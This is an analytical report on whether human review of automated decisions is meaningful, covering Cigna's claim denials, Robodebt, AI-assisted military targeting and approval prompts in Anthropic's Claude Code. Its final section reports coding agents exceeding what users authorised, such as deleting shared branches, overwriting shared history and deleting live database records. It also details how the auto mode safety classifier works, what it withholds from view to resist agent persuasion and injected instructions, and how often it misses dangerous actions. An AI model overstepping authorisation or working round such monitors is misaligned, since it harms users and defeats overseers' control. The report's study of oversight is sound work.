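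According to the plaintiffs in the Cigna case, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed clinician, competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician who signs a batch of denials might still appear to comply. A stricter amendment, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software tools from denying care on these grounds and requires the clinician to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The amendment sets no minimum review time, but a doctor who never opens the file would find it hard to meet this requirement.

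### The conditions for meaningful review

The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The EDPS adds that organisations must give reviewers enough time. The table applies these five requirements to PxDx, as ProPublica reported it, and to the online phase of Robodebt.

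| What the reviewer needs | PxDx | Robodebt's online phase |
|---|---|---|
| A way to intervene | A director could presumably decline to sign | No officer had to approve an averaged debt |
| Relevant information | Codes and coverage rules, but no patient file | Tax office totals, often without fortnightly pay |
| Authority to override | On paper; no figures on its use | Officers could act if a recipient disputed the debt |
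| Intentions that fit the role | Monthly scorecards showed how fast directors cleared cases | Targets favoured the number of notices, according to the EDPS |
| Enough time | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | None before the debt was raised |

More time alone would not have fixed either process. A Cigna director with ten minutes per claim but no patient file could only have confirmed that the codes did not match, which the software had already found.

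People can also have formal authority to overrule software but little practical freedom to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

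Intentions may be the hardest condition to meet, because employers shape them. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one without that design, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer may therefore have time, information and authority and still approve whatever suits the employer. The conditions help identify what a checkpoint lacks, but the EDPS gives no evidence of how many errors reviewers catch when all the conditions are met.

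### Whether oversight mandates do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then gives false reassurance, and governments can adopt flawed or contested algorithms on the grounds that a person will correct them. When something goes wrong, the employee who was supposed to catch the error is blamed instead of the agencies and companies that chose the system. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show by testing that the proposed oversight works, and undergo public review before using the system.

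Cigna's defence fits this argument well. The company cited its doctors' involvement as proof that it had followed the plans, so it was defending the process with signatures that the process itself had made meaningless. Robodebt fits less well, because the government went ahead without having an officer approve each debt. It evidently did not need a nominal reviewer to make the scheme look acceptable.

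Elish argues that such a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the operator's expense. One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. According to the EDPS, US investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's inadequate measures to keep drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but brought no criminal charges against Uber.

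The pattern is weaker in the two bulk-decision cases. Executives designed Cigna's process, but individual doctors' names appeared on the letters and then in the press. The patients, however, sued the company. In Robodebt, the burden fell first on recipients, who had to disprove the debts, and the Royal Commission later directed much of its criticism at ministers and senior officials. An operator is perhaps most exposed to blame after a single visible accident, when investigators can trace the last action to one person. When there are hundreds of thousands of similar decisions, it is clearer that whoever set the policy is responsible.

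Defenders of oversight mandates accept much of this criticism. The EDPS warns that relying on operators as the final safeguard risks legitimising defective systems, and it wants unlawful systems banned outright. But it regards oversight as one useful protection among several. It summarises a 2023 proposal by Johann Laux to design the rules on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify each system in writing, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Overseers would have narrow mandates, and affected people could go to court. Laux does not claim that these measures would remove the risk, and the EDPS adds that they might fail where an organisation's own norms are biased.

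Laux and Green largely agree on testing and justification. They differ mainly on whether a duty to have a person decide is worth imposing before anyone has shown that the person can do the job. The Cigna case offers some support for imposing it. The patients' claim that they were owed money failed, but their claim that a medical director should have decided went forward because the plans promised that. Such a duty gives people something to enforce even when they cannot yet prove that the outcome was wrong. But enforcement is slow; three years after the suit began, the parties were still negotiating the deadline for asking the court to certify a class.

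## Military target selection at machine speed

Patients and welfare recipients could at least appeal. Nobody can appeal an air strike, so someone has to catch any mistake beforehand.

Armed forces call the sequence from first detection to strike the kill chain. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised it with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds details from Pentagon demonstrations and from documents by Palantir, the main contractor. The table combines the two accounts.

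| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone images | Confirm or reject the labels |
| Locate | Puts data from many sensors on one map | Compare the sources |
| Decide whether the target is lawful and worth striking | Displays the data and forwards the request | Approve or refuse |
| Assign a weapon | Ranks the available options by time, distance and fuel | Choose one |
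| Strike | Transmits the order | Give the order |
| Assess the damage | Shows new images and stores the assessments | Judge the result |

Software does most of the searching and matching, while people make the formal decisions. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Analysts now also use language models to answer questions, look for patterns among thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

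### Maven's speed and its missing error rate

Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If every decision had to go through one commander, each would get 3.6 seconds.

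In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is about 342 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the campaign after three weeks.

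These figures don't show how many proposed targets people rejected or how long they spent on each. On the first day, the United States struck a target about every 86 seconds, but different people can review targets at the same time, and staffs had probably prepared many of these targets before the war. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no error rates to support the claim. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed.

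One strike that day hit a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. Breaking Defense puts the death toll at 175 or more and says the reported cause was outdated intelligence. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The published accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the target or what the person who approved it saw, so the strike is not evidence that the software failed. Breaking Defense notes that such errors also happened before AI.

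### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting systems comes from people who say they used them. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described software that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that the account rests on six unnamed intelligence sources. The Guardian published a similar report based on the same sources, so it is not independent confirmation.

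The central allegation, in a passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces, is that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure the person was male. At that speed, one officer could approve 180 people an hour. According to Fortune (2024), before the war the army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had identified the target as a senior Hamas operative.

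The investigation also reported that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples: a man with the same name as a Hamas member, and someone who had inherited a phone number. Checking the target's sex might catch the second error if a woman now had the number, but it could not catch the first. If 10% of 1,000 names are wrong and reviewers catch almost none of the errors, the army approves nearly 100 misidentified people as targets.

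According to Abraham's sources, the 10% error rate came from a sample of several hundred names that intelligence staff checked by hand. The army then authorised wide use of the system. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate an error rate, but it does not identify which of the unchecked names are wrong, and this sample did not measure what errors the 20-second check caught.

The Israeli military disputes the account, saying that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Responding to the 2024 reports, it denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Officers could have spent only 20 seconds on an examination even with that rule in place, so the denial does not settle what happened in practice.

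The Gospel, an earlier Israeli system, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. The military has acknowledged using it and has said that it aims for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. As with VioGén in Spain, close agreement would not prove that people had checked the recommendations carefully. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 a day, but his figures don't show how accurate the system was.

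At least one senior officer regarded human review as an obstacle. In a 2021 book, he argued that a machine could remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. +972 identifies him as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, in the extract on AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024).

### How approval becomes nominal

If the allegations are true, the Israeli army explicitly allowed officers to skip the examination. A checkpoint can also fail without such permission. If new software raises the number of proposed targets from six an hour to 60, the commander must still approve each one, but has one minute per target instead of ten. One of Abraham's sources, an officer identified as B., described a gradual change of this kind. According to Common Dreams, B. said that verification took just a few seconds, though officers had done other checks at first.

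The approver also loses independent information. Stanley said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow and, according to Probasco, prone to error, but several people handled the evidence and might notice a contradiction. An approver who sees everything on one screen depends on what the software shows. If the database lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school, the map and the target file may both repeat the error, and looking at them longer won't reveal it.

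Checking a target can take much less work than finding it. According to CSIS, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Once software has picked out a building, however, a person may need only a few minutes to compare it with a recent map. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, describes a dilemma in which there is little reason to use the software if people redo its work, and little reason to have the people if they don't. The dilemma is weaker than it looks because a person can add something without repeating the search, if they have evidence that the software did not use and enough time to look at it.

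### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping this 2012 wording without clarifying it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

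Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. These definitions do not depend on how carefully the operator selects, so a target that software proposed and a person approved in a few seconds would apparently still count as the operator's choice. The directive therefore restricts removing the operator more clearly than it prevents operators from approving targets with little scrutiny.

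In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

The Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets in April. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text for an article that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The text also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements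 can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about the future.

The Pentagon is setting up a command for drones and other unmanned systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed banning those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks. It would also keep them away from civilians and require that a person can supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

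UN talks have not produced such rules. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts was still discussing a draft text in 2025. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported in mid-2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagreed about how to define an autonomous weapon.

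### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's language model, Claude, was available in Maven during the war with Iran. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was therefore about uses of AI other than helping people choose targets. Its contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these restrictions with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

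In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws and ordered the removal of its products. Two courts later reached different results, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation because the law behind it required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, reasoning that building restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating how the product works.

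The Washington judges did not rule on whether a person should approve strikes. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but considered its motives irrelevant under that law. Anthropic said it was considering further court review. Even if it had won outright, its restriction would not have prevented nominal human review, because a system in which a person briefly approves every target is not fully autonomous.

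### When an adversary's speed matters

The case against human approval starts from the idea that the side that decides faster has an advantage. AI can shorten almost every step except the human decision. If only one side removes that step, the other will always be slower. The new US doctrine uses this reasoning when it suggests that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

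The argument for removing human approval has become stronger as target preparation has become faster. Suppose preparing a target takes 55 minutes and approving it takes five. Removing the approval saves 8% of the time. If software cuts preparation to one minute, approval takes five of the remaining six minutes, and removing it makes the process six times as fast. But if the weapon then takes 30 minutes to reach the target, removing the approval shortens the total from 36 minutes to 31, or by 14%.

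The Cipher Brief makes the argument for only some decisions, starting with cyberattacks. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first observed use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for someone to review each repair may well be attacked before the repair is in place. The article acknowledges that the argument is harder to make for lethal force. A trend in cyberattacks is also little evidence of how much a human decision delays an air strike.

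Missile defence leaves little time for human review. A missile detected 30 kilometres away and travelling at one kilometre a second arrives in 30 seconds, so a 20-second check would leave ten seconds for the interceptor. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* allows for this by exempting certain defensive weapons from its special senior-level review if an operator supervises them and they target objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption covers defence against urgent or massed attacks on crewed bases, ships and vehicles.

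Automatic defence can also kill friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Such a design might suit a heavy missile attack, but these crews faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

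A mobile target such as a rocket launcher may drive away a few minutes after firing, so a long review can mean losing it. But a commander can decide beforehand what counts as a launcher and where crews may attack one, which leaves less to check when one is found.

The argument that there isn't time for human checks is weak for planned strikes. A building doesn't move, so staff can check days before an attack whether it is still a barracks. Much of the work that Lavender reportedly did could also have been checked in advance. An officer may have to act quickly when a suspect appears, but analysts could have examined earlier whether he is a militant. The last check can then be limited to what may have changed, such as whether civilians have arrived.

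Reviewing a large number of planned targets takes more people, but each review doesn't have to be short. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift each. Training that many reviewers would take time, but 63 is a small number compared with the Iraq cell's staff of 2,000. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, 22 people would be enough.

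### Proposed redesigns and their evidence

The ICRC recommends setting limits on place, time and target type in advance. People then make the main decision before the fighting speeds up. Trading limits in finance work similarly, but markets can often cancel a mistaken trade. Limits need precise wording. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular group of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A limit could settle this by ending the authorisation as soon as the group breaks up.

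Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the chief executive of Anduril, an American weapons company, said that an operator must make the final decision to attack with its Altius drone, although the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. This is some evidence that armed forces can restrict capable weapons in practice, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the operators catch.

A minimum review time would address the most striking allegation about Lavender, but the evidence that it would help is indirect. Skitka's students made as many errors when told to verify every message as when they were not, and a Cigna doctor with more time but no patient file would have learned little. A minimum would still let commanders calculate how many reviewers they need. At ten minutes per target, one person can approve no more than six an hour, so a staff of 20 could not review 1,000 in that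 time.

Independent second sources address the lack of information more directly. If two sources each wrongly confirm a target 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If both copied the same outdated record, the error rate stays at 10%. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This might catch a school that a military database lists as something else, though public maps can be wrong too. The new doctrine also suggests using AI to compare data from several platforms. Neither proposal includes measurements of how often it catches errors.

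The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, has published five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting. The drafts are meant for units to develop further and are not based on use in combat.

Better evidence might come from a bill that the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a database of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress. Such records would help investigators find out why a strike went wrong, but would not reveal errors that nobody recognised. Exercises like those of the 18th Airborne Corps could reveal some of these. Organisers could plant errors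 among the practice targets, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the approvers reject.

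## Approval prompts for coding agents

In 2026 Anthropic placed dangerous commands among the requests that its coding agent, Claude Code, sends people for approval. People refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands. Targeting exercises could use a similar test.

A coding agent writes and changes programs in many steps and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked permission for most of those steps. Anthropic has since given most of the approvals to a second AI model. Unlike in the previous three cases, the organisation rebuilt the process once the human check had become less effective.

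### How the agent asks for permission

A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a payment page. Claude Code reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs commands to test the result. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it. Claude Code waits for that answer, so the user is in the loop.

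Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch, even though this checkpoint is in theory much better than the ones at Cigna or in Robodebt. The user can refuse any command and take as long as they like, and a bad command would usually damage their own work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that the average user is a developer who can read commands and judge the risk.

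One reason developers approve prompts without careful review is the number of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. At 100 prompts a day and half a minute each, careful review would take 50 minutes. The agent is idle during that time, so a developer who wants the task finished has good reason to click "approve" and move on.

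Many users bypassed the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, which removed even nominal review.

### Approving plans and approving actions

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. As with VioGén in Spain, the rate alone doesn't prove that people had become careless. Most commands are harmless, and users approve more commands from an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

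Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes any code, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. A plan usually comes once, before the work starts, and describes the whole change, so the user can check whether it is what they wanted. A command comes partway through the work, and judging it may require remembering the agent's last ten steps. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the agent keeps planning and the user can tell it what to change.

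But users who reject a plan haven't necessarily caught anything dangerous. They may prefer a different design, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. A plan also can't reveal a harmful command that the agent only decides on later. Anthropic reports no test with dangerous steps planted in plans, so the catch rate for plans is unknown. The 39% does show that people are willing to object when asked a question they can answer.

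Approving a plan has also become a bigger decision. In the current version, the first approval option normally also switches the session to auto mode, where software replaces most later prompts. The plan may then be the last thing a person approves before the finished code.

### One dangerous command per tester

For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. In this report's terms, each tester met one seeded error.

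Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier, the AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action in auto mode. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
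|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier caught 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). Whether that improvement justifies asking every user to approve every command depends on how much harm those six commands would have done.

The gain is smaller than it would have been if people and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes. People would then have refused about 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or roughly 16. They refused six (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Six is a small number, but the pattern suggests that the commands that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people.

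People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who got through many prompts may have been hastier to begin with, so tiredness might explain only part of the fall.

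The 17% is perhaps the more important figure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so rest breaks alone would probably not have fixed the checkpoint. The radiologists in Evans's hospital study had the job of finding cancer, whereas the testers' job was to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. Still, the testers didn't all approve commands automatically, since they refused the dangerous ones more than four times as often as ordinary users refuse prompts in general.

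Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It says that, at companies that adopted auto mode, users of the mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study. With nothing of their own at risk, they may have approved actions more readily than they would at work, where they would also know which files matter. Being observed, however, may have made them more careful.

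Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this test. This is a serious gap, because a useless classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

Evidence from real use suggests the same. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, serious harm would have been equally common across all sessions in the two modes.

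### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is a form of routing. Claude Code checks each action against the steps below in order, and the first step that applies determines the outcome. The table leaves out some exceptions.

| Step | Kind of action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything that the user's own rules cover | Claude Code allows it, refuses it or asks the user, as the rule requires |
| 2 | Reading files, or editing files inside the project | The action goes ahead |
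| 3 | Almost everything else, including most commands and network access | The classifier allows or blocks it |
| 4 | An action that the classifier has blocked | The agent receives a reason and looks for another way |
| 5 | A third block in a row, or a twentieth in the session | Claude Code goes back to asking the user |

As an exception to the first step, Claude Code sets aside the very broad rules that many users had written to avoid prompts, because those rules would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply. Users can also write rules that force a prompt, so a team can require a person to approve every upload to its shared code and automate the other checkpoints.

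Edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers normally keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions. The user can inspect the changes later and undo them. People therefore check the edit after it is made instead of before, so the check depends on how well they review finished code. Changes to some protected files still go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the classifier examines the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so few need the slower second one. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run.

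In the March design, the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue its way past the check. It also removed the contents of files and web pages the agent had read, since these might contain misleading instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. However, the omissions also remove evidence the classifier could use. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

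By default, auto mode's classifier blocks actions such as sending confidential data outside the project, changing live systems and deleting things irreversibly. It also has to check whether the user authorised the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (unused lines of work in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared copy. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

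A blocked action normally goes back to the agent, because most blocks can be false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 100 of a million agent actions are dangerous. If the classifier catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, it stops 89 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. If it sent every block to a person, only about 2% of those prompts would concern a real danger, and users would soon learn to approve them all. When the agent handles the block, a false alarm usually means only that the agent has to try again.

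Auto mode prompts the user only after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions, and it resumes once the user approves the action. These prompts are rarer than the old ones and concern actions the classifier has already refused, so people may take them more seriously. But Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If the prompts keep turning out to be false alarms, users might get used to approving these too.

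Some runs have no user to ask, such as when a scheduled program starts the agent overnight. In March, repeated blocks ended such a run. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working without carrying out the blocked action. Returning the decision to a human therefore protects only sessions where someone is present.

### The classifier's own errors

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of them. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, or about 40 actions.

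The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped what the user had authorised. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of these, and the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic evidently accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

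In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. That action is related to the request, but the request doesn't authorise it. Human approvers who read the prompt presumably do better, since they know what they meant.

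Anthropic's current documentation has more explicit rules on consent. A user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. Permission for one action does not normally extend to the next. These rules address the weakness found in March, but Anthropic's August results do not include a new figure for that kind of case.

The 17% from the March cases is not directly comparable with the 11% that the classifier missed in the August test. The August commands were clearly dangerous, while the March cases came from real work and often looked like reasonable attempts to solve a problem. Anthropic selected the March cases partly because an employee had refused them, so they don't measure how well people would have done. Outside firms also tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, and in one test the classifier still missed about 7%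 after improvements.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." The August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the kind of attention that most of the testers did not give. A developer who approves a hundred commands a day probably won't give it either, though one who has to approve only two such changes a week may well do so.

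Another approach is to limit what the agent can reach. In a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, the agent can work freely on the project but has no network access unless someone allows it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. It also doesn't depend on anyone judging each command correctly. But users must configure the sandbox for every new thing the agent needs, and it can't protect the files inside.

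### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as an option for testing. Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions on 14 August. Large organisations still had to switch it on.

Auto mode has spread further since October, and interactive sessions now start in it on every plan, both in the terminal and in VS Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, confirmed this in a check on 12 November. Runs without a user present still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use the configuration for US health-privacy rules. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

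On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps as well, on the same three subscriptions. The published safety data come only from Claude Code. Users of the other apps are less likely to understand a command, which weakens the case for asking them to approve one, but they are also less likely to notice when the classifier wrongly allows something.

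### How experienced users supervise

Many users had stopped approving each step long before auto mode became the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an analysis of millions of interactions with Anthropic's agents, which the company published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

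Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. That would move the user from in the loop to on the loop. Experienced users may interrupt more often without objecting more often, because a new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting. People who stay with the tool for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

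Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were only partly trying to prevent harm. In 32% of cases, they wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped. It has since called this form of supervision fallible too, because users must be attentive and technical enough to notice when the agent goes off track. This becomes harder as the agent's commands grow more complicated, and even harder when users supervise several agents at once.

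On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. It most often asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 11% of cases it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic described these pauses as an important safety mechanism. Auto mode partly counteracts them by encouraging the agent to continue without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them.

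The February study also warned policymakers against requiring human approval for every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The August test supports that argument and is the kind of evidence Ben Green wants before anyone relies on a human overseer. However, it comes from a company that would benefit from fewer interruptions.

### Rules of thumb among developers

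Interviews give a better idea of what people do when they aren't approving each command. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) in July and August 2025, before auto mode existed. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative.

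This conflicts with Anthropic's data less than it first appears to. Even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps run uninterrupted, and the developers in the interviews mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. One found that correcting the agent halfway through didn't work and that it was better to stop it and start again.

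The developers used four rules of thumb to save time when reviewing the results. One was to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One developer read the plan and said they didn't care what the agent did in between. Another was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several developers recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests, and passing tests are even weaker evidence if the agent wrote them.

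The third was to skim. One developer checked whether the changes matched the agent's own explanation of them, which is the information Anthropic withholds from its classifier. Finally, developers trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, which meant relying on it most where they were least able to find its mistakes. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it looked legitimate, but admitted they weren't a good judge of the language.

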